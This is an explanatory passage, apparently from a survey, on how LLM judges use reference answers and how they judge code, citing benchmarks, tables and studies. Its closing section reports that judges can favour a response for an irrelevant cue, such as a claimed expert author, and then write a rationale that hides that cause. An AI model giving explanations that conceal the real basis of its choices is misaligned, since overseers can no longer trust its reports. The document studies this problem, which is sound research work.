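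When both responses in a pair reach the right answer, a reference that gives only that answer may make the judge less likely to notice a flawed derivation in one of them. A worked solution also gives the judge intermediate results to compare. Krumdick and colleagues used expert answers of this kind, and their annotators had marked a response wrong if any part contained an error, so the high agreement in their tests may not carry over to an answer key with only final results. A drawback of worked solutions is that a sound response may use a different method and share few steps with the reference.

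## References for questions with many good answers

When a question has many good answers, the reference is only one of them, so closeness to it is not the same as quality. Sound solutions to a physics problem should reach the same result even if they share few steps, but two good travel posts about Hawaii may have nothing in common. Suppose the reference is a post about hiking on Kauai, and the judge has to choose between a dull post about the same hikes and a lively one about food in Honolulu. The lively post is better, even though the dull one is closer to the reference. Summaries, essays and advice raise the same difficulty.

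This problem predates LLM judges. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a conversation about a break-in, where the reference reply is "When was the break-in?" A metric that counts shared words penalizes the equally sensible reply "Was anything stolen?" An LLM judge can recognize that both replies make sense, so it could use a reference without requiring a match.

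### Two prompts that explain how to use the reference

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier prompts gave the judge a reference but little guidance on how to use it. They wrote two prompts that include such guidance.

The first, RefEval, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. The judge has to check the candidates' facts against it, identify what makes it helpful, accurate and natural, and compare how closely each candidate matches it. Material that goes beyond the reference counts against a candidate. The judge still makes the final choice by deciding which candidate follows the instruction better.

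RefMatch instead has the judge decide which candidate is more similar to the reference. The judge first identifies which aspects of the reference are essential for the instruction. Shared words or formatting don't count if a candidate fails to do what the user wanted. Both prompts require a verdict with no explanation.

Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs from five datasets with human labels: the natural and adversarial parts of LLMBar, MT-Bench, InstruSum (summaries written to follow detailed instructions) and HREF (tasks such as rewriting and classification). The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o wrote the references. The table gives accuracy averaged over the judges, the datasets and both response orders.

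| Prompt | Reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LLMBar prompt | None | 72.3% |
| LLMBar prompt with explanation first (CoT) | None | 71.2% |
| Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt | None | 73.7% |
| LLMBar reference prompt | Judge's own answer | 73.3% |
| LLMBar reference prompt | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's answer | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

The CoT result fits the earlier findings on general preferences. Having the judge explain its reasoning before its verdict raised accuracy by 0.8 points on MT-Bench and lowered it on the other four datasets.

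### Separating the reference from the instructions

RefEval beats the plain prompt by 6.8 points, but it adds both new instructions and a reference. The reference-free prompt helps separate their effects because it is almost the same as RefEval without the parts about the reference. It scored 73.7%, so the general instructions account for 1.4 points of the gain, and the reference together with the guidance on using it accounts for the other 5.4.

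The reference helps much less without instructions for using it. Adding GPT-4o's answers as references raised the score of LLMBar's plain prompt by only 1.7 points and that of a prompt from HREF by 2.3. With the same LLMBar reference prompt, judges scored just 0.7 points higher with GPT-4o's answers than with their own. The prompt's wording matters even when the judge has a good reference and instructions to use it. A variant of RefEval built around LLMBar's rules scored 75.2% with the same references.

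The 5.4-point figure is approximate. Shi and colleagues also report accuracy for each judge, and these accuracies average 75.8% for the reference-free prompt and 80.0% for RefEval, a difference of 4.2 points. Based on these averages, the general instructions matter almost as much as the reference.

Weak judges gained the most from RefEval. Switching from the reference-free prompt to RefEval raised Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. Gains were more than 7 points on HREF and on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, but 3.5 on InstruSum. On MT-Bench, RefEval scored 76.7%, practically the same as the 76.5% that the HREF prompt reached without a reference.

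These datasets are a mild test of how well references work for questions with many good answers. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because they are more subjective, and used only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed.

### Strong judges and edited references

GPT-4o gained little from references it had written itself. Its average accuracy was 86.8% with the reference-free prompt, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. The drop with RefMatch illustrates that the response closest to the reference is not always the better one. A weak judge is more accurate when it looks for the response most like GPT-4o's answer than when it relies on its own judgment, but GPT-4o is less accurate.

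To test whether human references help strong judges, Shi and colleagues chose 23 adversarial LLMBar pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged. One of the researchers revised GPT-4o's references for these pairs without seeing the candidates. With RefEval and the revised references, accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 86.7% to 88.6% for GPT-4.1.

This is weak evidence. A gain of 1.6 points on 319 pairs is about five pairs, and because GPT-4o had misjudged the selected pairs, almost any change in its verdicts on them would be an improvement. Shi and colleagues also report a different score for GPT-4o with its unedited references on this dataset, 88.9%, which is higher than its score with the edited ones.

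References also made the 11 open judges agree with each other more often, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%. More agreement isn't necessarily good, since judges that share a reference may also share its mistakes. But two judges with accuracy $p$ that err independently agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which rises by 5.7 points when $p$ goes from 73.7% to 79.1%. The observed rise of 4.8 points is therefore no more than we would expect from better accuracy.

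### Training on reference-guided labels

Shi and colleagues then had two models label their own training data: Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference for each of 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total. Each model first trained on these references as demonstrations.

Next, the model wrote five responses to each instruction and judged all ten pairs, making about 600,000 comparisons. The responses with the best and worst average results became a preference pair for DPO. The model judged with RefEval in one version and with the reference-free prompt in another. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model, so the difference comes from the labels. For comparison, Shi and colleagues chose pairs with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference, and with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference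 data.

The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a judge compares the model's responses with GPT-4's.

| Source of the DPO labels | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Model without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
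| Model with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Compared with labels made without references, RefEval labels raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. They matched or beat ArmoRM's labels in three of four comparisons and required no preference data. The AlpacaEval gains are well outside the margins of error, but on Arena-Hard the margins overlap for both models.

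Language models also score both benchmarks (GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard), and Shi and colleagues report no human comparison of the trained models. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so a model that learned to write more like DeepSeek-V3 would probably score higher even if people did not find its responses more useful.

A second run with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini is harder to interpret. For Llama, RefEval labels gained 1.8 points over reference-free labels on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from a related model, and GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4o-mini. But AlpacaEval's judge is also from OpenAI, and the gain there was small. The uneven result suggests the averages of 5.3 and 3.6 points could change considerably with another set of references.

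### Human answers as references

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested human-written references in *HREF*. They collected four human preferences for each of 1,752 pairs across 11 kinds of task. The annotators did not see the references. Human references raised agreement with the annotators from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4 and from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, but lowered it from 58.7% to 56.8% for the smallest Llama model. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's results on eight kinds of task.

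| Task | No reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Writing, such as a poem about tacos | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Extracting information | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Summarization | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

These results partly fit the objection that a reference penalizes good answers that differ from it. The reference helped most where the answer lies in the supplied material and hurt on brainstorming and open questions. But it also helped on creative writing and hurt on fact checking, the reverse of what the objection predicts. GPT-4's results went the other way on both tasks, falling one point on creative writing and rising 3.5 on fact checking. Each task has only about 160 pairs on average, so changes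 of a few points could be due to chance.

Because of this variation, Lyu and colleagues choose a method for each task. Llama-3.1-70B judges brainstorming and summarization without a reference and most other tasks with one. For open questions and fact checking, they replace the judge with a small model that measures each response's similarity to the human answer. This combination agreed with the annotators 69.4% of the time, more than the annotators agreed with each other (67.0%). However, they chose the methods using the same pairs they used to measure agreement, so the 69.4% is probably somewhat too high for new data.

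### References adapted to the responses

In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by making a new reference for each pair of responses. A model picks one response at random and improves it, using the other as guidance. The judge then compares both original responses with the improved version. In the Hawaii example, the reference might become a better post about food in Honolulu, or a better one about hiking on Kauai with some of the other post's liveliness.

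The table shows GPT-4's accuracy as a judge with no reference and with either its own answer to the instruction or a response it had revised as the reference. AlpacaFarm is a set of human preferences on general instructions.

| Benchmark | No reference | Own answer | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

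Revision needs another model call, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. A majority vote over three reference-free judgments reached only 71.9% on AlpacaFarm and 74.9% on LLMBar.

One AlpacaFarm instruction is to assign the words "Happy, Joyful" to the correct word group. The candidates were "Happy -> Emotions" and "Emotions", and people preferred the second. GPT-4 itself answered that the words are synonyms. That answer is valid, but when it was the reference, GPT-4 faulted both candidates for not mentioning synonyms and chose the first. When the reference was revised to "Emotions", GPT-4 chose the second, but the revision had practically decided the verdict because the new reference was identical to that candidate.

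A reviser sees the candidates, as a judge does in solve-first judging, so it may keep a mistake that an independent answer would expose. This may be why revised references did slightly worse than GPT-4's own answers on LLMBar. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related reason, that LLMBar's instructions tend to have a single best answer, so it is less important for a reference to resemble the candidates.

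Adapted references also take more work to produce. With five responses to each of 60,000 instructions, as in Shi and colleagues' training experiment, a developer would need 600,000 revisions instead of 60,000 references.

### Evidence that references penalize valid answers

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for the objection. When GPT-4 scored story endings, giving it a human-written ending as a reference lowered its rank correlation with human scores from 0.238 to 0.176. For a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge, the correlation fell from 0.257 to 0.088. For translations, where good answers resemble each other much more, human references raised GPT-4's correlation from 0.346 to 0.415.

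They also compared responses to the same kind of task. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's own answer improved its judgments more when the responses were similar to that answer, while its accuracy without a reference hardly varied with similarity. But human references gave no benefit on a data-to-text task, although they closely resembled the responses.

Shi and colleagues' training results by type of task support the same conclusion, but less clearly. RefEval's advantage over reference-free labels was substantial on coding and mathematics for both models. On creative tasks, it was smaller for Qwen but still considerable for Llama. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well is harder on open-ended tasks and takes more training than their Qwen model had received. This is a guess, since they compared only two models, which differ in many other ways.

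To help the judge accept more kinds of good answer, Shi and colleagues put three references in one prompt and had it look for the best match to any of them. This prompt scored 74.8%, while a similar prompt with one reference scored 76.5%. *CLEV* (2025) also found that judges struggled with several reference answers to factual questions. Judging the pair separately with each reference and taking a majority vote worked better, but it raised RefEval's accuracy only from 78.2% to 78.9% on the four datasets tested.

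### Evidence that similarity is still useful

Even a crude measure of similarity to reference answers can predict human preferences well. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU, a machine-translation metric that counts the sequences of one to four words that a response shares with the references and penalizes short responses. With references from five language models, people preferred the response with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on model responses. Always choosing the longer response matched people's preferences in 65.1% of pairs, and two strong reward models matched them in 76.7% and 77.6%. BLEU compared well with the reward models on writing and poorly on mathematics, even though writing questions have more good answers, partly because the same mathematical result can be written in many ways.

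These results depend on the references. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU matched more than 72% of preferences. With one from a very small Qwen model, it matched 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's references, it matched only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses.

Chang and colleagues also trained models to maximize BLEU, which should hurt creative writing if BLEU penalizes valid answers for differing from the reference. A Qwen model trained this way scored 66.7 on creative tasks, against 67.2 for one trained with a reward model. A language model gave those scores. Two people also compared 120 pairs of responses from the two models across all kinds of task. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both were co-authors but did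 not know which model had written which response.

So penalizing some valid answers doesn't necessarily ruin the labels. A good reference also shows the right facts, the requested format and a suitable length, and a response that lacks these is often the worse one. The penalty matters most when both responses meet those requirements but differ in approach, like the two Hawaii posts.

### Whether the reference's style carries over

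A judge may also reward a response for sharing the reference's tone and layout. RefEval somewhat encourages this by having the judge compare how closely each response matches the reference's "helpful, accurate, and natural" manner.

Word overlap could explain more of the training gain on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Labels chosen with ROUGE produced about 60% of RefEval's gain on Arena-Hard, but improved the fine-tuned models' AlpacaEval scores by only about 2 points, compared with 19 to 21 for RefEval. ROUGE does not measure tone or formatting, which may also affect the benchmark judges' choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with identical content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose. On 30 of the pairs, four of the five judges chose markdown 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o, the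 judge for Arena-Hard, showed almost no preference. The paper did not test AlpacaEval's judge.

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a judge can benefit from a reference without favouring its style. Their judges strongly preferred model responses when comparing them with human answers. Yet the same human answers, used as references, improved the judges' agreement with people more than references from GPT-4 Turbo did. Human references also brought Llama-3.1-70B close to choosing longer and shorter responses equally often.

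Developers can avoid a model answer altogether by giving the judge a rubric, a list of requirements written for the particular question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion and the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $z_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. For the Hawaii post, a rubric might give 3 points for recommending attractions, 2 for describing a cultural experience and −2 for inventing a place. The hiking post and the food post could both earn the full 5 points, but the judge would still have to decide which is more engaging.

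## Judging code

Like a mathematics problem, a programming task has right and wrong solutions, and a developer can often tell them apart by running them. But it also has many good answers, as open-ended writing does, because two programs with hardly a line in common can do the same thing. A single wrong character can break a program that otherwise looks convincing, so a judge that only reads the code can easily miss the fault.

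### An off-by-one error

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the even numbers from 1 to n, including n itself. Response A is short and has a clear description:

```python
def count_even(n):
    """Count the even numbers from 1 to n, inclusive."""
    return sum(1 for k in range(1, n) if k % 2 == 0)
```

Response B is clumsier:

```python
def count_even(n):
    c = 0
    x = 2
    while x <= n:
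        c = c + 1
        x = x + 2
    return c
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so A never checks n. This makes no difference when n is odd. For n = 5, both functions return 2, having counted the numbers 2 and 4. For n = 6, B correctly returns 3, but A returns 2.

| What the judge does or receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Explains its comparison | A is shorter and clearer. The judge may never check where `range` stops. |
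| Traces an input by hand | Both return 2 for n = 5. They differ for n = 6, if the judge follows both loops correctly. |
| Sees the reference `return n // 2` | The right output for any n, but the code resembles neither response. |
| Sees a reference like A, but with `range(1, n + 1)` | The missing `+ 1` in A. A careless judge may notice only that A is nearly identical. |
| Sees test results | A fails for n = 6. If the tests use only odd numbers, both pass. |

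Tracing is useful only with the right input, and models don't always trace reliably. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark of code reasoning, found that models sometimes reach the right output without working out the intermediate states correctly, and that their performance varies between equivalent programs.

Comparing two responses becomes much easier once the judge finds an input on which they disagree. If they disagree for n = 6, for example, at most one is right for that input, and the judge can find out which, if either, by listing 2, 4 and 6.

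### CodeJudgeBench

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests of code judges on preference pairs. They started from 1,055 competition problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection that keeps adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Several strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the candidate responses. Jiang and colleagues paired a correct response with an incorrect one and dropped problems that didn't have both.

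| Task | What the judge sees | What makes a response correct | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | The problem and two programs | It passes all of LiveCodeBench's unit tests | 2,103 |
| Code repair | The problem, a faulty program, its error message and two repairs | It passes all the unit tests | 2,409 |
| Unit-test writing | The problem and two tests, each an input with an expected output | The expected output matches the dataset's | 840 |

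The study compared 26 judges, none of which could run code. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose a winner, and its accuracy is the average over the two orders. The general-purpose models used the *JudgeBench* prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first, while models trained for judging used their own prompts. The study had no version without the judge's own answer, so it doesn't measure how much solving first contributes.

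| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 67.1% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
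| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning, trained to judge | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Ordinary, trained on code | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Ordinary, trained to judge | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

Reasoning models did far better than the rest. QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer, by 19 points. The non-reasoning models all averaged below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the general-purpose ones were told to solve the problem first. Prompting them for short reasoning was apparently not enough for these problems.

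Training models specifically to judge didn't help either. RM-R1-32B, which was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored five points lower than that model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data for training judges contains too little code and too many general preferences.

Unit tests were the hardest task for most judges. To decide whether a test is right, the judge has to work out the correct output for a given input from the problem statement alone. It needs the same skill to decide whether `count_even(6)` should return 2 or 3. Qwen3-8B was right on 71% of the code-generation pairs but only 54% of the unit-test pairs, so even if it found an input on which two programs disagreed, it would often be unable to tell which output was correct.

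Accuracy also varied widely with difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 99% of the easy code-generation pairs and 62% of the hard ones, where most judges scored below 50%. But Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the leading judges got a pair right, so the low scores on hard pairs partly result from that definition.

### Order, comments and explanations

Swapping the order of the two responses changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B did better on all three tasks when the correct response came second. Qwen3-32B did better when the correct response came first in code generation but second in code repair, so a single adjustment can't correct its bias on both tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

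When ten judges instead scored each program separately from 1 to 5, most of them gave both programs the same score in 45–60% of code-generation pairs. Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 45.5% of pairs, chose wrongly on 7.6% and tied on the rest. Counting half of the ties as correct gives it an accuracy of 69%, compared with 72% when it compared the programs directly. A developer who can discard the ties might still prefer separate scores from this judge, because 86% of its remaining labels were right. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, however, was wrong more often than right on the pairs it didn't tie.

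Jiang and colleagues also tested whether judges do better when they see only the code. Their 12 judges averaged 71.4% accuracy with the full response, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with uncommented code. Removing the comments lowered accuracy for ten of the 12. Accuracy fell further on programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65.4% with the full response to 60.8% with uncommented code. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, it did slightly better without the surrounding explanation.

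Comments may help a judge because they state what the code is supposed to do. The word "inclusive" in response A, for example, could prompt a judge to check where the range ends. But it could also lead the judge to skip that check, since the author seems to have handled the issue. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in the published version of *CodeJudgeBench* that misleading comments and changed variable names also alter verdicts. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), superficial changes of this kind lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 26.7 points.

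### Reference programs

A reference program usually helps a judge, but it is less decisive than a reference answer in mathematics. In *CodeJudge*, Tong and Zhang (2024) had models decide whether individual programs were correct, with and without a reference program in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of a judge with a plain prompt.

| Benchmark | No reference | Reference program |
|---|---|---|
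| HumanEval-X (introductory tasks) | 65.2% | 76.0% |
| APPS (competition problems) | 40.3% | 52.7% |
| BigCodeBench (tasks using many libraries) | 41.7% | 65.8% |

Despite gains of 11 to 24 points, the code judge was still wrong on about a quarter to a half of the programs. In mathematics, the correct answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH pairs by a similar amount, 27 points, but took it to 94%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and formats. A likely reason for the difference is that deciding whether two programs always give the same output can be as hard as judging one of them alone, while checking whether two numbers match is simple. *MCTS-Judge* (2025) compared three code judges on three benchmarks and also found that removing the reference usually lowered accuracy, by up to 22.5 points, although in one case accuracy rose slightly.

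A judge can also approve code that can't run, even when it has a reference program. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), Qwen-2.5-72B judged 53,888 answers from a model that had begun to produce invalid Python, usually by closing one bracket too many. The judge saw a reference program each time, yet it approved 60.6% of the answers that failed Python's syntax check and 83.4% of those that passed. If a developer used such separate verdicts to label pairs of one valid and one invalid program, and the verdicts were independent, 57% of the pairs would tie and 10% would get the wrong label. Python's parser would find every syntax error without running the code.

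There is some evidence that judges mark down correct programs that differ from the reference, but it is thin. Tong and Zhang give an example in which the task is to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. One response is nearly identical to the reference but leaves out a step and fails. Another works but builds the words one character at a time. ICE-Score, an earlier prompt that has a model score code from 0 to 4, gave these results:

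| Response | No reference | Reference program |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, nearly identical to the reference | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Correct, nearly identical to the reference | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Correct, written differently | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The reference raised the scores of both programs that resembled it, including the faulty one. The faulty program therefore tied with the correct program that did not resemble the reference, although the judge had scored them differently without it. This is a single example, and without a reference the same judge also gave the faulty program the same score as an empty function. With Tong and Zhang's own prompts, both correct programs received full marks with and without the reference. One of those prompts lists common faults by severity and classes the use of a different algorithm as negligible.

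Such guidance probably matters as much for code as Shi and colleagues found it does for general instructions. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce language-modelling research, gives the judge a reference program alongside the candidate but has it assess the candidate against the specification. The prompt specifically mentions off-by-one errors and missing checks.

The evidence for having the judge write its own solution is even weaker. With the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first, accuracy was only 38% on a set of hard programming pairs. Other prompts without that step scored between 26% and 42%. As with any other reference, the judge still has to decide whether a different-looking program does the same thing. But if the judge can run code, it can run its own program and both candidates on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

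### Judges that can use tools

Those pairs come from *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's system, a model decides which tools would help with each response. The system can search the web to check facts, or run code to test a program or check arithmetic. A model then compares the two responses with the tools' results in its prompt. If no tool seems useful, the system uses the ordinary judge's verdict.

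| Type of response | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 78% | 80% |

The gains on code are the largest, but they partly reflect how Findeis and colleagues built the pairs. The correct programs came with the dataset, while GPT-4 wrote all the incorrect ones. The ordinary judges scored well below 50%, probably because they preferred GPT-4's style. Running the programs corrected for that preference. The preference would matter less if one model had written both responses.

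On easy programming problems, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. GPT-4-class judges already got more than 97% of those pairs right, so running the code could correct few judgments, while mistakes in running it could spoil many. The results in mathematics were mixed. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools reached only about 56%, and the Arena-Hard prompt without tools did better. On another set of mathematics problems, judges with tools beat that prompt.

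For chat and safety, where the tools were little help, accuracy fell by at most about 2 points. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 errors by the tool-using system. In nine, it had picked the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response refused an unsafe request. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, let judges write and run Python before choosing between two responses. They tested existing models and trained Qwen3-8B to use Python when judging. The table gives accuracy on four kinds of pairs, with Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning mode turned off.

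| Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash: no tool | Tool | Qwen3-8B: no tool | Tool | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeJudgeBench | 66.5% | 66.3% | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 86.5% | 85.2% | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 85.5% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Instructions with checkable limits (IFEval) | 75.0% | 84.0% | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |

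Without training, the ability to run code helped judges with mathematics and instructions but not with code. In one pair, the user wanted a letter in capitals with the letter O at least 40 times. A few lines of Python counted 58 and 60, and found that the second response wasn't entirely in capitals. Qwen3-8B had counted 23 and 20 by reading, and chose the wrong response. Code can fully check an instruction like this, but to test a program, the judge has to invent inputs that might expose a fault and also know the right outputs. Running `count_even(5)` on both responses would only make a judge more confident that A works.

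After training, the tool-using judge did better on all four kinds of pair. Some of that improvement comes from training rather than the tool, since a text-only judge four times the size, RRM-32B, reached 76.3% on CodeJudgeBench. Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data without the tool, and it did worse than the tool-using judge on reasoning and following instructions but slightly better on chat and safety.

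### Judges that look for a failing input

A judge can support its verdict on a program with a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, such as n = 6 for response A. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to search for such inputs. The model receives a problem and one program, without official tests or a reference solution, and can write and run its own tests. It then gives a verdict. If it rejects the program, it usually also has to supply code that generates a failing input.

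They tested it on 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, written by five language models and five human programmers.

| Version of the model | Verdict accuracy, easier problems | Verdict accuracy, harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Tools, no special training | 85.6% | 65.3% |
| Tools and training | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Two thirds of the programs were faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would score about 67%. The model without tools did no better than that, so reading the code had not helped it judge. Without training, tools helped greatly on the easier problems but hardly at all on the harder ones, which require more carefully chosen inputs. After training, the model found a failing input for 79% of the faulty programs on harder problems, up from 46%. Newer large models can judge well even without tools. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94.8%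 on the easier problems and 82.4% on the harder ones.

A valid counterexample is better evidence than a written explanation, because someone else can run it. But failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is correct. Confirming a counterexample requires knowing the right output for that input. Deng and colleagues used a reference solution for this check, after the model had given its verdict. A developer without a reference solution would have to work out the right output.

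### What tests can settle

If a dataset has good tests and one response passes them while the other fails, the developer doesn't need a judge to label correctness. The gold labels in CodeJudgeBench come from such tests, and even the best judge's choices differed from them on 18% of pairs. Running code takes time and needs a secure environment, but these are small problems compared with training on wrong labels.

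Tests can still miss faults. If a fault affects a share $f$ of inputs, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen tests all miss it is

$$(1 - f)^k.$$

For response A, where $f$ is one half, five random tests miss the error only 3% of the time. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, even 100 random tests miss it 37% of the time. People who write real tests try to include difficult cases, but their tests miss faults too. Deng and colleagues used 1,046 programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before other users found inputs that broke them. The model they trained found a failing input for about half of these programs. So a judge can still be useful after both responses pass, especially if it can search for new tests.

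Tests can also reject correct programs. The prompts in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, don't state the function name that the tests call, so a correct function with another name fails. Fetanat generated 128 answers to each problem with an ordinary Qwen model, and at least one answer passed for only 12% of the problems. In a separate run whose prompts included the names, the figure was 79%.

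Some tasks, such as Tong and Zhang's example of web scraping, have no tests because the tests are hard to write. When tests do exist and both responses fail, pass-or-fail tests give the same result to a program that needs only a small repair and to an empty function, while a judge can identify the first as partly fulfilling the request.

When both programs work, the choice may depend on readability, efficiency or how well the result suits the user. Judges are much less accurate at these choices. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested judges against developers' own choices. The highest accuracy was 61% for code completions, 58% for programming chats and 47% for edits to existing code. Judges that did well on standard benchmarks didn't reliably do well on this test. Skywork Critic 70B, which led on RewardBench, was mid-range on completions and edits.

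Running the program can also help with these preferences. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes AutoCodeArena, which runs each program and gives its output to the judge. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a second model operates the finished program as a user would, and the judge sees a record of what happened. This led to better agreement with human preferences than showing the judge only the code, or the code and a screenshot. A reward model trained only on these records agreed with people 69.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for one trained only on the code. The best version, trained on both, still agreed with people only 70.8% of the time.

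## When the reasoning defends a biased choice

A developer who doubts a label can read the judge's rationale, but this explains the preference only if the rationale gives the real reason. A judge may favour a response because of something irrelevant, such as its supposed author, and then argue for that response on its merits. The argument can be convincing, and the developer can't tell from the text that the judge preferred the response because of its supposed author.

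### How a rationale can follow a choice

A rationale written after the verdict can't have produced it, and even one written first may follow a choice the judge has already begun to make. If a line in the prompt attributes response A to an expert, the rationale is more likely to open with praise for A, which in turn makes a verdict for A more likely. The line affects the verdict through the rationale, even though the rationale never mentions it. A judge can copy a candidate's mistake into its own solution in much the same way.

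The finding comes from work on CoT in general. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased models towards particular answers to multiple-choice questions, for instance with worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models often produced reasoning that led to (A) without mentioning the pattern.

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict. It can be unfaithful even if every statement in it about the responses is true, so careful reading won't expose the problem.

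### A test that changes one cue

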